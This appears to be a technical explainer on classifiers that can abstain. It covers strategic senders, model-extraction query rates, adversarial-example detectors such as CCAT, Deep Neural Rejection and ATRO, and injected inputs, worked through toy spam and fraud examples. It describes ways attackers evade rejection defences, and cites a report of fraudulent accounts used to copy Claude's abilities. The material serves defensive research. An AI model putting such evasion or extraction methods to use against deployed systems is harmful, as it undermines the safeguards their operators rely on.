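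### Why the option to abstain cannot hurt

Alkarmi and her co-authors hold f fixed and look only for the best r, which is simpler than the bilevel problem of choosing both. They prove that the best r never gives a higher loss than f alone, whatever the distribution of senders and the cost c. The learner can set r = 1 everywhere, which means never abstaining. Senders then face the same choices as they would without a reject option, so the loss is the same, and the best r can't do worse. The guarantee covers only the best r, and finding it requires knowing how senders will respond.

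They also show that the learner needs to depart from Chow's rule only where f is positive. No sender moves to a point that f refuses, so the only senders who can be there are those who started there. If they stay, errors and abstentions compare just as they would without manipulation, so Chow's rule is still optimal. If they move away, the learner's choice at that point makes no difference. Abstaining there also doesn't change anyone's incentives, because a sender gains nothing from either a refusal or an abstention.

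Accepting more of f's positive decisions gives senders more places to move to. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, if f approves the inputs most likely to be qualified, the best rule never accepts everything that Chow's rule accepts plus more. They conclude that a learner facing strategic senders abstains more. The theorem is slightly weaker than that, because it allows the best rule to abstain on different positive inputs rather than additional ones.

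### An example with one feature

Suppose senders have a single feature x, uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A sender is qualified if x is at least 0, and f approves exactly those values. A sender loses γ(z − x)² points by moving from x to z, so its reach, the farthest it will move to gain 1 point, is K = 1/√γ. The learner abstains whenever |z| is below a threshold T.

Chow's rule never abstains here, because the true feature determines the label with certainty. With a reach of K = 1, every sender between −1 and 0 then moves to 0 and gets approved. They make up a quarter of all senders, so the loss is 0.25.

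With a threshold T, approval starts at T instead of 0, and the senders between T − K and T move to T. The table shows the results for K = 1.

| T | Who moves | Unqualified senders approved | Abstentions | Loss, c = 0.3 | Loss, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 0 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 25% | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.30 |

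The best threshold is 1 for c = 0.3, with a loss of 0.075, and 0.5 for c = 0.6, with a loss of 0.125. Between these two thresholds, a small increase in T adds two abstentions for every unqualified sender it keeps out. An error counts as a loss of 1 and two abstentions as a loss of 2c, so the increase is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5. A badly chosen reject rule can do harm, as in the last cell, where the loss of 0.30 is more than the loss without abstention.

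At T = 1, unqualified senders no longer move, but the qualified senders between 0 and 1 now have to. The average distance moved over all senders is 0.125 with or without abstention, so the option to abstain only shifts the effort from unqualified senders to qualified ones.

### The cost of a symmetric band

At T = 1, the learner's whole loss comes from abstaining on senders between −1 and 0, whom f would have refused correctly. The learner abstains on them because the reject band is symmetric around zero. The result about refused points implies that the learner should follow Chow's rule below zero and never abstain there. If the learner abstains only between 0 and 1, the same senders move to 1, nobody remains in the band, and the loss is 0 for any c.

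The learner could get the same result without abstaining by moving the classifier's own threshold from 0 to 1, but the model rules this out by keeping f fixed. For K up to 2, the benefit of abstention in this example therefore comes from raising the threshold for approval.

Raising the threshold for approval harms the people who deserve it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people of getting the right decision the social burden. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that any gain in accuracy over the classifier that ignores strategic behaviour also raises the social burden. In the example with K = 1, where approval is worth 1, raising the threshold to 1 increases the burden from 0 to about 0.17. Milli and colleagues also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and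 they recommend a threshold between the one that ignores manipulation and the most accurate one.

### When senders can move further

With K = 3 and c = 0.3, every unqualified sender can reach 0, so the loss without abstention is 0.5. The best threshold for the symmetric band is T = 2. Senders above −1 can reach 2, so the learner approves the unqualified senders between −1 and 0, which adds 0.25 to the loss. Senders below −1 stay where they are and the learner abstains on them, which adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, for a total of 0.325.

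However, abstention increases manipulation by unqualified senders. All of them move without abstention, by an average distance of 1, while only half move with it, but by an average of 2.5. Averaged over all senders and counting only movement by unqualified ones, manipulation rises from 0.5 to 0.625. For c below 0.5, abstention has this effect when K exceeds √8 (about 2.83).

This result also depends on the restricted form of the rule. Thresholds in the model stop at 2, the highest feature value, so approval is always available at one point. If the learner abstained on everyone, the loss would be c = 0.3, which is less than 0.325. If it refused everyone below 0 and abstained on everyone else, the loss would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Neither rule gives anyone a reason to move, so manipulation would fall to zero. The second rule does better than any change in the classifier's threshold, which could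 reduce the loss only to 0.25, but the learner would have to give up automatic approval altogether.

### What the game leaves out

Choosing T = K requires the learner to know the reach exactly. If the learner expects a reach of 1 and sets T = 1, but senders can move 1.5, the loss with c = 0.3 is 0.1625 instead of the 0.1125 it could have had. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner who knows neither the senders' true features nor their costs and has to learn from repeated encounters. It compares the learner's average loss with that of the best fixed classifier, allowing for how senders would have responded to that classifier instead. The learner in this paper has no reject option.

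Alkarmi and colleagues tested their model only on simulated senders with a single feature and left multiple features for future work. They added noise to the labels and drew 100,000 senders for each threshold. The best threshold was higher with strategic senders than with honest ones, and the difference shrank as the feature became harder to change. Abstention reduced the harm from manipulation most when changing the feature was neither easy nor prohibitively hard. It helped less as the noise or the penalty for abstaining increased. Since the simulated senders followed the model's best response, these results don't show how real people would react.

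The model also treats an abstention as final, though in practice a person might review the case and discover the manipulation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the learner check individual claims and punish false ones. In their example, an applicant can get a loan by overstating assets, which lowers the applicant's payoff by 0.2 points, or by earning a credential, which lowers it by 0.6. Getting caught lying lowers it by another 2 points. With a 5% chance of detection, the average loss from lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, the average loss is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. In the earlier game, a reject rule can increase the loss from lying only by requiring a bigger lie.

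Some senders can also try again. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), a person takes a series of tests, each of which can promote them, demote them, or abstain and leave them at the same level. People can improve their real ability or fake it, or do both, and faking takes less effort per unit. But some of a real improvement carries over to the next test, while a faked one has to be repeated. Huang and colleagues show that if each test is only slightly harder than the last, a person who never fakes can do better in the long run than one who never improves. With other sequences of tests, faking is the better policy and completely unqualified people reach high levels.

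### What an abstention tells a sender who is still learning

All these senders know the classifier and the reject rule. An attacker like Lowd and Meek's has to learn about them through queries, and an abstention is one of the possible answers. In a single-author preprint, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that the best rule against an attacker who knows the classifier can be the worst against one who is still learning it.

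Attackers sometimes send queries on a very large scale. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 statement in which the AI company Anthropic said that three competitors had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and copy the models' abilities.

The analysis compares two rules that abstain on the same share ᾱ of ordinary inputs and otherwise give the classifier's true label:

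- The random rule abstains on any input with probability ᾱ.
- The near-boundary rule abstains on every input closer than δ to the decision boundary, with δ chosen to give the share ᾱ.

An attacker who knows the classifier wants approval for an input within some distance δ_G of the boundary. If δ is at least δ_G, the near-boundary rule abstains on every such input and the attacker never succeeds. The random rule hardly delays the attacker. With ᾱ = 0.3, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, so three attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But the near-boundary rule stops only attackers who cannot go beyond δ_G. In the one-feature game, senders with enough reach moved to the edge of the band.

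An attacker who is still learning the classifier gets more information from an abstention under the near-boundary rule than under the random rule. Suppose a fraud filter approves payments with a risk score below some value b that the attacker doesn't know. If the filter abstains on a payment with a score of 0.4, the attacker can infer that b lies within δ of 0.4 under the near-boundary rule, but learns nothing about b under the random rule.

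### How many queries the attacker needs

Gaikwad derives the number of queries an attacker needs to build a copy that disagrees with the classifier on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the two rates are

- d/ε under the random rule, in the worst case,
- d·log(1/ε) under the near-boundary rule.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. For linear classifiers it is the number of features plus one. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is 1,000 and the second, with base-2 logarithms, is about 66.

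The second rate assumes that δ is no larger than roughly ε. With a wider band, an abstention locates the boundary only to within δ. This gives limited protection, because an attacker who just wants approval only needs to find the edge of the band, where abstentions turn into approvals, rather than the boundary itself. The first rate applies to unfavourable distributions of inputs. For linear classifiers with log-concave data, such as normally distributed data, the preprint finds no gap beyond constant factors.

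Even the worst-case gap is doubtful. The model lets the attacker submit any input, but the proof of the d/ε rate assumes that each query has only a small chance, about ε/d, of hitting any one of d decisive inputs. An attacker who can choose inputs would submit those d inputs directly. The proof of the d·log(1/ε) rate does let the attacker choose inputs, using a binary search that halves an interval each time a label arrives. An abstention only ends that search sooner. Under the random rule, the attacker could run the same search and repeat any query that gets no label, which would take about d·log(1/ε)/(1 − ᾱ) queries.

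Gaikwad concedes this for a single feature but argues that the gap remains in other cases. As proved, the two rates seem to differ more because only one of the attackers can choose inputs than because the reject rules differ. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear filters already used this kind of search, with only labels to go on.

The evidence that abstentions can help an attacker is better for unreliable labels. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a labeler who makes more mistakes and abstains more often close to the boundary. The paper's method submits inputs at three points along an interval and compares how often the labeler abstains at each. If the labeler abstains clearly less often at one of the outer points than at the middle one, the boundary must lie closer to the middle, and the search can discard the quarter of the interval beyond that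 outer point.

Suppose that, at a small distance Δ from the boundary, a labeler answers with probability proportional to Δ^α, and its advantage over random guessing is proportional to Δ^β. A classifier that randomises its answers near the boundary would be unreliable in this way. For a target error of ε, an earlier method needed about ε^(−α−2β) queries, while the method that uses abstentions needs about ε^(−α). With α = β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the earlier method needs a million queries and the newer one a hundred, before constants and logarithmic factors.

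The abstentions help only if they become more frequent towards the boundary. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so the learner can't use abstentions to tell where in that range the boundary lies. Abstaining near the boundary can also slow learning by withholding the most useful labels. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) reports experiments in which the learner had to choose its queries from a fixed pool, and a labeler who abstained near the boundary made the task harder.

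### Mixing the two rules

A provider worried about both kinds of attacker could use the random rule with probability λ on each input and the near-boundary rule otherwise. An attacker who knows the classifier then needs an average of 1/[λ(1 − ᾱ)] attempts. By Gaikwad's formula, an attacker still learning the classifier needs a number of queries proportional to 1/(1 − λ), up to the rate for the random rule.

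With ᾱ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the first attacker needs about 3 attempts, and the second needs only twice as many queries as with λ close to 0. Slowing the second attacker by a factor of 100 requires λ = 0.99, and the first then gets through in 1.4 attempts on average. A mixture therefore gives much protection against one attacker only if it gives almost none against the other. If attackers can search with labels alone, even the hundredfold delay is an overestimate. The preprint leaves open whether a rule that adapts to an attacker's past queries could do better.

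### The seven tasks

In the experiments, two attackers copied a logistic regression classifier on seven tasks. One submitted random inputs and received only their labels. The other also received a counterfactual for each input, which is the nearest point on the other side of the boundary. The last column shows how many times more queries the first attacker needed to reduce disagreement between the copy and the original to 2%.

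| Task | Features | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold, from census data | 68 | more than 25 |
| Questions that ask for a number | 384 | 40 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 384 | 200 |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 200 |
| Sports news | 384 | about 5 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | about 5 |
| T-shirt or pullover | 784 | about 10 |

Neither attacker encountered an abstention, so these results don't test either reject rule. A counterfactual also reveals far more than an abstention. For a linear classifier like these, the line from an input to the nearest point on the boundary is parallel to the weight vector, so one counterfactual determines the whole boundary. The simulated attacker needed more than one because it trained a new classifier on the answers instead of calculating the boundary directly. Gaikwad acknowledges that counterfactuals are more informative and leaves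 a test with real abstentions for later.

A separate test on the census and question data did include abstentions, against an attacker who knew the classifier and could make up to 50 attempts. The attacker succeeded in all 200 trials when the classifier abstained at random 30% of the time, and in none when it used the near-boundary rule. But δ was set at the 90th percentile of the distances to the boundary, so the near-boundary rule abstained on about 90% of inputs. Random abstention at that rate would still have let the attacker through more than 99% of the time. A near-boundary rule that abstained on only 30% of inputs would have covered a narrower band, and the attacker could have submitted inputs just outside it that the classifier approved.

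## Rejecting perturbed and injected inputs: methods, tests and limits

A reject rule can stop attacks by abstaining on most inputs, as Gaikwad's near-boundary rule did. Anyone scoring such a rule has to decide how to count the abstentions, and researchers have done this in different ways.

### Which rejections count as failures

Without a reject option, the usual measure is the robust error. This is the share of inputs that an attacker can get mislabelled with some change within the perturbation budget ε. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, extends the measure to classifiers that can abstain. An input then counts as a failure in either of two cases:

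- The classifier mislabels or rejects the unchanged input.
- Some change within the budget makes the classifier accept the input with a wrong label.

Rejecting an input counts as an error only if the attacker has not changed it. Without this penalty, a classifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A stricter measure counts every rejection as an error.

Suppose the toy filter again sends a message to a human reader when its score lies strictly between −1 and 1, and the sender can lower any score by up to 2.2. The table shows what happens to four spam messages.

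| Original score | Lowest score after the attack | No reject option | Reject option, every rejection counts | Reject option, Tramèr's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.7 | fails | fails | fails |
| 1.5 | −0.7 | fails | fails | passes |
| 3 | 0.8 | passes | fails | passes |
| 4 | 1.8 | passes | passes | passes |

The reject option raises the robust error from 50% to 75% by the strict measure and lowers it to 25% by Tramèr's.

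The choice can matter even more in practice. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) re-examined CCAT, a 2020 method that trains a network against attacks and rejects images on which its confidence is low. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT rejected only 1.8% of unchanged digits, and its error by Tramèr's measure was 24.5%. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, and it fails on all of these digits if such rejections count as failures.

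### Inputs far from all training data

The magnitude of a linear SVM's score grows with distance from the boundary, so a reject band does not reject inputs that lie beyond it. If the sender deletes both instances of "cheap" from the toy message and writes "meeting" 100 times, the score is −50 − 1 = −51. The filter delivers the message with more apparent confidence than it assigns to any real email, although no legitimate message looks like this one.

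An SVM with an RBF kernel behaves differently. Its score is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the αᵢ are the coefficients of the training examples. Every term in the sum fades to zero as x moves away from the training data, so the score approaches b. If |b| is below the rejection threshold, the SVM rejects every input that is far enough from all its training examples.

Suppose two spam filters use a single feature x, with spam clustered around x = 2 and legitimate mail around x = −2. The linear filter's score is x/2, the RBF filter's score is exp(−(x − 2)²) − exp(−(x + 2)²), and both reject any message that scores between −0.5 and 0.5.

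| x | Linear score | Linear decision | RBF score | RBF decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | spam | 1.00 | spam |
| 0 | 0 | reject | 0 | reject |
| −2 | −1 | legitimate | −1.00 | legitimate |
| −5 | −2.5 | legitimate | −0.0001 | reject |

A spammer who starts at 2 has to reach −1 to get past the linear filter and about −1.17 to get past the RBF filter, so the RBF kernel adds little to the distance. The RBF filter blocks messages that overshoot, but not those that closely imitate legitimate mail.

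### Deep Neural Rejection

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new list of numbers. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) uses these lists as features for SVMs. It trains an RBF SVM on each of three layers of a pretrained network. Each SVM produces a score for each of ten classes, and a fourth RBF SVM combines those 30 scores into a final score for each class. The system picks the class with the highest final score, or rejects the image if that score is no higher than a threshold θ.

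An earlier version used only the last layer. Small changes to an image can make its last-layer features look just like those of another class, so Sotgiu and colleagues also used other layers to make this harder.

They tested the system with an adaptive attack, which solves

minimise s_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of s_j(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here s_y is the score of the true class, and j runs over the other classes except rejection. The attacker therefore looks for an image that scores high in some wrong class, because one that only scores low in the true class might be rejected.

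They ran the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with θ set to reject 10% of unchanged images. Without an attack, the plain network was slightly more accurate than the two rejection systems. Under attack, both rejection systems did better, and the three-layer version did slightly better than the one-layer version. For small changes, the share of rejected images rose with the size of the change. Larger changes made the attacked images resemble training images in the features that the SVMs use, so the SVMs accepted them.

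Sotgiu and colleagues also recommended checking that the attack itself works. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with one from another class, so accuracy must eventually fall to zero as the allowed change grows. If it doesn't, the attack is missing changes that would fool the classifier.

Four of them later helped run a re-test that used this idea. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original evaluation on 100 images and found an accuracy of 75% under attack. The attack had not converged on any of the images, and it still failed on all ten images they tried without the budget limit. It took too few steps and sometimes got stuck in the reject region. After they gave the attack more steps and changed its objective to avoid the reject region, accuracy fell to 3%.

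A standard automatic attack reduced accuracy to 2% with one objective but only to 20% with another. The second objective divides by differences between class scores, and an RBF SVM gives all classes nearly equal scores when an image is far from the training data. These flat scores allow the SVM to reject such images, but they also leave some attacks without a useful direction. Han and Rubinstein described the same problem for ordinary RBF SVMs.

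Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already reported a similar outcome in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and found ways past all of them. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the specific defence.

### Training against attacks with a reject function

Deep Neural Rejection is trained without attacks. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020), short for adversarial training with a rejection option, instead trains a classifier f and a separate reject function r against an attacker. For each training example, the attacker picks the change within an ℓ∞ budget ε that maximizes the learner's loss. The loss follows Chow's rule, with 1 for a wrong label and c for a rejection, so rejecting a changed input is penalized, unlike in Tramèr's measure.

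These costs are hard to minimise directly, so Kato and colleagues use the convex loss that Cortes and colleagues proposed for learning f and r together. If both functions are linear, with weights w for f and u for r, the attacker's best change has a simple formula, as it does for the ordinary hinge loss. With the constants Cortes and colleagues used, the worst-case loss is

max(1 + ½[r(x) − y·f(x) + ε‖u − y·w‖₁], c[1 − (r(x) − ε‖u‖₁)/(1 − 2c)], 0).

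The first part covers an attacker who wants the learner to accept a wrong label, and the second covers one who wants to force a rejection.

Suppose the toy filter uses the reject function r(x) = x₁ − 1, so it accepts a message only if "cheap" occurs more than once. The original spam message has f = 0.5 and r = 1, so the first part of the loss is 1 + ½(1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Since ‖u − w‖₁ = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 1 per feature can raise this to at most 1.5. The attacker does so by adding one "meeting", which lowers f to 0 and leaves r at 1. Removing a "cheap" would lower f further but would also make the filter reject the message.

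Kato and colleagues' final training program is printed with the signs of both ε terms reversed, so it assumes the changes that help the learner most. The paper by Wu and colleagues contains the same slip. Kato and colleagues also used a Gaussian kernel in their experiments, and the linear formula doesn't describe changes to the original input for that kernel.

The table gives their errors for c = 0.2 on two small public datasets, with the share of rejected inputs in brackets. The methods that train against attacks used a training budget of 0.001.

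| Data and method | No attack | Attack size 0.001 | Attack size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **australian:** ordinary SVM | 0.199 | 0.316 | 0.527 |
| SVM trained against attacks | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.237 |
| reject function, ordinary training | 0.142 (19%) | 0.209 (6%) | 0.492 (0%) |
| ATRO | 0.131 (18%) | 0.130 (18%) | 0.131 (15%) |
| **diabetes:** ordinary SVM | 0.292 | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| SVM trained against attacks | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.307 |
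| reject function, ordinary training | 0.172 (76%) | 0.267 (27%) | 0.400 (0%) |
| ATRO | 0.174 (74%) | 0.173 (74%) | 0.168 (55%) |

Without training against attacks, a reject function barely helps at attack size 0.01, because the attack moves every input out of the reject region. On the australian data, training against attacks lowers the error from 0.527 to 0.237, and adding the reject function lowers it to 0.131. But Kato and colleagues do not say whether these errors include the penalty for rejecting inputs. If they do, the diabetes results are weak, since rejecting every input would give an error of 0.200 at any attack strength.

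At attack size 0.1, ATRO rejects no inputs and has the same error as the ordinary SVM, 0.553 on the australian data and 0.400 on diabetes.

Kato and colleagues also applied ATRO to a neural network trained to pick out airplanes among the CIFAR-10 photographs. With each pixel changed by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the error was 16.7% for ATRO and 32.7% for a network with a reject function but ordinary training. Both rejected about 4% of the images. If one in ten test photographs showed an airplane, as is usual for CIFAR-10, always answering "not an airplane" would give an error of 10%.

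### Charging more for rejecting small changes

ATRO applies the same penalty to every rejection, and Tramèr's measure applies none to rejecting changed inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on the size of the change. If a self-driving car rejects a speed limit sign with a barely visible mark on it, a person may have to take over unnecessarily. A heavily altered sign may be impossible to read, in which case rejecting it is the best the car can do.

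They consider two cost functions for rejecting a change of size r:

- The step cost is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 if it is larger.
- The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 for an unchanged input to 0 at the edge of the budget.

For each input, the attacker chooses between causing a wrong label, which gives a loss of 1, and causing a rejection, which gives a loss that depends on the size of the change. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all inputs.

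In the example with four spam messages, let the size of a change be the drop in score, so that the budget is 2.2. With α₀ = 0.5, the step cost counts a rejection as a failure if the change is at most 1.1. The filter rejects the message with score 1.5 after a drop of just over 0.5, so this message now counts as a failure. The message with score 3 must drop by more than 2 before the filter rejects it, so its rejection adds no loss. The total robust loss is 0.5, which lies between the values from the two earlier measures, 0.25 and 0.75. With the ramp cost and t = 1, it is about 0.47.

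Chen and colleagues show that a reject option can reduce this loss. They take an ordinary classifier and reject every input within δε of its boundary. Suppose the classifier labels all unchanged inputs correctly and each lies at least ¾ε from the boundary. Without rejection, an attacker who can change inputs by up to ε succeeds on every input closer than ε. With δ = ¼, a change of less than ½ε leaves the input outside the reject region with the right label. A larger change can take it at most ¼ε past the boundary, where the classifier still rejects it. The loss is then zero if there is no penalty for rejecting inputs changed by ½ε or more.

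Computing the exact distance from an image to a neural network's decision boundary is usually impractical. Consistent prediction-based rejection therefore attacks each incoming image with PGD, a gradient attack, within a small radius and rejects the image if its label changes. One set of attacks designed to test the method looks for small changes that it rejects, and another looks for larger changes that it accepts with a wrong label.

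The table compares it with CCAT and with a network that rejects images when its confidence is low. The last two methods in each group use networks trained against attacks. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data and method | Step cost, only unchanged inputs | Step cost, changes up to 5% of budget | Ramp cost, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST:** CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
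| low confidence | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| consistent prediction | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 |
| **CIFAR-10:** CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| consistent prediction | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

CCAT is the only method in the table whose loss changes much when the cost includes rejections of small perturbations. Consistent prediction has the lowest loss except on MNIST with the ramp cost. There, it rejects many larger changes to digits that the network could have labelled correctly, and the ramp cost still penalizes those rejections. On CIFAR-10, the reduction in loss from 0.500 to 0.429 is modest. When the attacker's budget was twice the one used in training, the loss rose to 0.781, compared with 0.849 for low-confidence rejection.

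### A separate verifier

More recent work has not removed the problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the original classifier as it is and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of unchanged images.

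The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attacker looks for changes to an image that make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label and the verifier stop predicting the true one. The attacker prefers images whose internal features resemble those of genuine members of the wrong class, and the verifier learns to recover the true label.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attacks that took both the classifier and the verifier into account. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, whichever of three attacks they used. With the C&W attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, 96% did. The figures were similar on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On STL-10, another set of photographs, they were 51% for the three attacks and 38% for C&W.

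The verifier did much better than detectors based on the classifier's confidence or features when attacks limited the change to each pixel. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that training against attacks on both networks accounted for most of the gain. Imitating internal features mainly helped accuracy on unchanged images.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr offers a reason to expect limited gains from rejection. He calls a classifier with a reject option a detector and proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The new classifier has no reject option, and its robust error is no higher than the detector's. It works as follows:

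1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

To see why this works, let x be an original input that the detector handles correctly at radius ε, and let x̂ be a version that the attacker has moved by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds a point, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, by the triangle inequality. The detector is robust up to that distance, so if it accepts the point, it gives the right label.

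For example, the one-feature RBF filter accepts inputs between about 1.17 and 2.83 as spam and inputs between about −2.83 and −1.17 as legitimate mail. For a spam message at 2, it is robust to changes of up to 3.1. If the sender moves the message to 0.5, the filter rejects it. The new classifier then searches within 1.55 of 0.5, from −1.05 to 2.05. The filter classifies every point it accepts in that range as spam, so the new classifier correctly labels the message as spam.

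The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr's classifier is explicit but usually impractical, because the search in step 2 for a nearby accepted point can be intractable for a neural network. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

Tramèr also proves the converse by turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects every input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. Its accuracy on unchanged inputs may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects unchanged inputs that are this close to the boundary. The construction by Chen and colleagues gives the same factor of two when δ = ½ and there is no penalty for rejecting any changed input.

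Tramèr states this second result for any measure of distance, but his proof needs a point halfway between the original and the changed input. Yes/no features may not have one. Suppose a message can contain only one word, and is spam if the word is present and legitimate if it is absent. A perfect classifier is robust to changes of half a word, since no such changes exist. But no detector can accept both messages correctly and be robust to a one-word change.

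### What the reduction implies for published claims

Since the training data stay the same, a large gain from rejection implies a large gain in ordinary robust classification, unless unlimited computing time for classifying each input makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr knows of no way to exploit such time, and existing evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. This part of the argument is a judgement about current methods rather than a theorem.

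He applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. By the reduction, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claim for another detector was at least 74% on MNIST at 8.9, although the average digit is closer than that to a digit of another class. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and later attacks broke many of them.

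Some methods have a mathematically proven accuracy at each budget, so weak attacks cannot lead to overestimates. Tramèr found that results for these methods closely matched the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and the best detector had 37% at twice that budget, 8/255.

The newer results pass the same check. Consistent prediction had a loss of 0.429 at 8/255, or a robust accuracy of about 57% by Tramèr's measure. This implies a classifier with 57% accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's survey already had. The 2026 verifier stopped about 43% of the attacks that fooled the classifier. If attacks at 8/255 fool the unprotected classifier on nearly every photograph, robust accuracy with the verifier is about 40%, also well below 79%. Neither result requires a breakthrough, so both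 are more credible than the claims that failed the check.

Impossibility results for classifiers also extend to detectors. If no classifier can be both accurate and robust at radius ε for some task, then no detector can be both at 2ε. Tramèr gives the detector's radius as ε/2, but the reduction supports only 2ε.

The reduction applies to measures that don't penalize rejecting changed inputs and to changes whose size satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that it does not cover stickers placed on an image, because their size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels covered, which does not satisfy this inequality.

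### Inputs with no limit on the change

A spammer can also write an entirely new message, which no perturbation budget ε describes. A learner can still get a guarantee if the rule connecting inputs to true labels stays the same.

Suppose payments are fraudulent exactly when their risk score exceeds some unknown value b between 0 and 1. The learner has 99 correctly labelled payments with scores spread uniformly over that range. It can approve everything up to the highest legitimate score, block everything from the lowest fraudulent score upwards, and abstain in between. It then never makes a mistake, whatever score an attacker chooses. Unless b is near either end of the range, the learner abstains on about 2% of ordinary payments on average.

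With more features, classifiers that agree on all the training data may disagree over a large region, and abstaining on all of it could mean rejecting much of the ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues studied the general problem in 2020, and Edelman and Goel (2026) describe the setting in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*. The learner gets labelled examples from the original distribution and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen. It is guaranteed to make few errors on the test inputs it labels and to abstain rarely on inputs from the original distribution. It doesn't need to know how the attacker chose the test inputs, but it needs clean training data and the whole test batch before it labels anything.

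### Injected examples in a stream

An email provider has neither of these if attackers are already sending mail while it collects its data. Goel and colleagues introduced a model for this case, in which inputs arrive one at a time over T rounds. In each round, the input either comes from a fixed distribution or is one that an attacker has injected, and the learner never finds out which. After each decision the learner sees the true label, which is always correct, even for injected inputs. The learner's combined error counts

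- every wrong label,
- every abstention on an input from the fixed distribution.

The learner incurs no penalty for abstaining on an injected input. Injected inputs become training data for later rounds, so this model includes a limited form of poisoning.

The achievable error depends on whether the learner knows the fixed distribution. In the table, d is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used earlier. A linear classifier with two features has d = 3. The last column gives the value of the main term for a million rounds, without constants. The rows for unknown distributions also leave out logarithmic factors.

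| Distribution | Possible classifiers | Bound on combined error | Main term, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Linear, two features | at most d² log T | 124 |
| Unknown | Any set with d = 1 | at most √T | 1,000 |
| Unknown | Some set with d = 1 | at least √T | 1,000 |
| Unknown | Linear, two features | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Goel and colleagues proved the first two bounds, and the last two are new in Edelman and Goel's paper. Knowing the distribution is a demanding requirement because the learner must be able to compute any property of it exactly. Estimating the necessary quantities from data in a straightforward way would take about T^(cd) samples, for some constant c.

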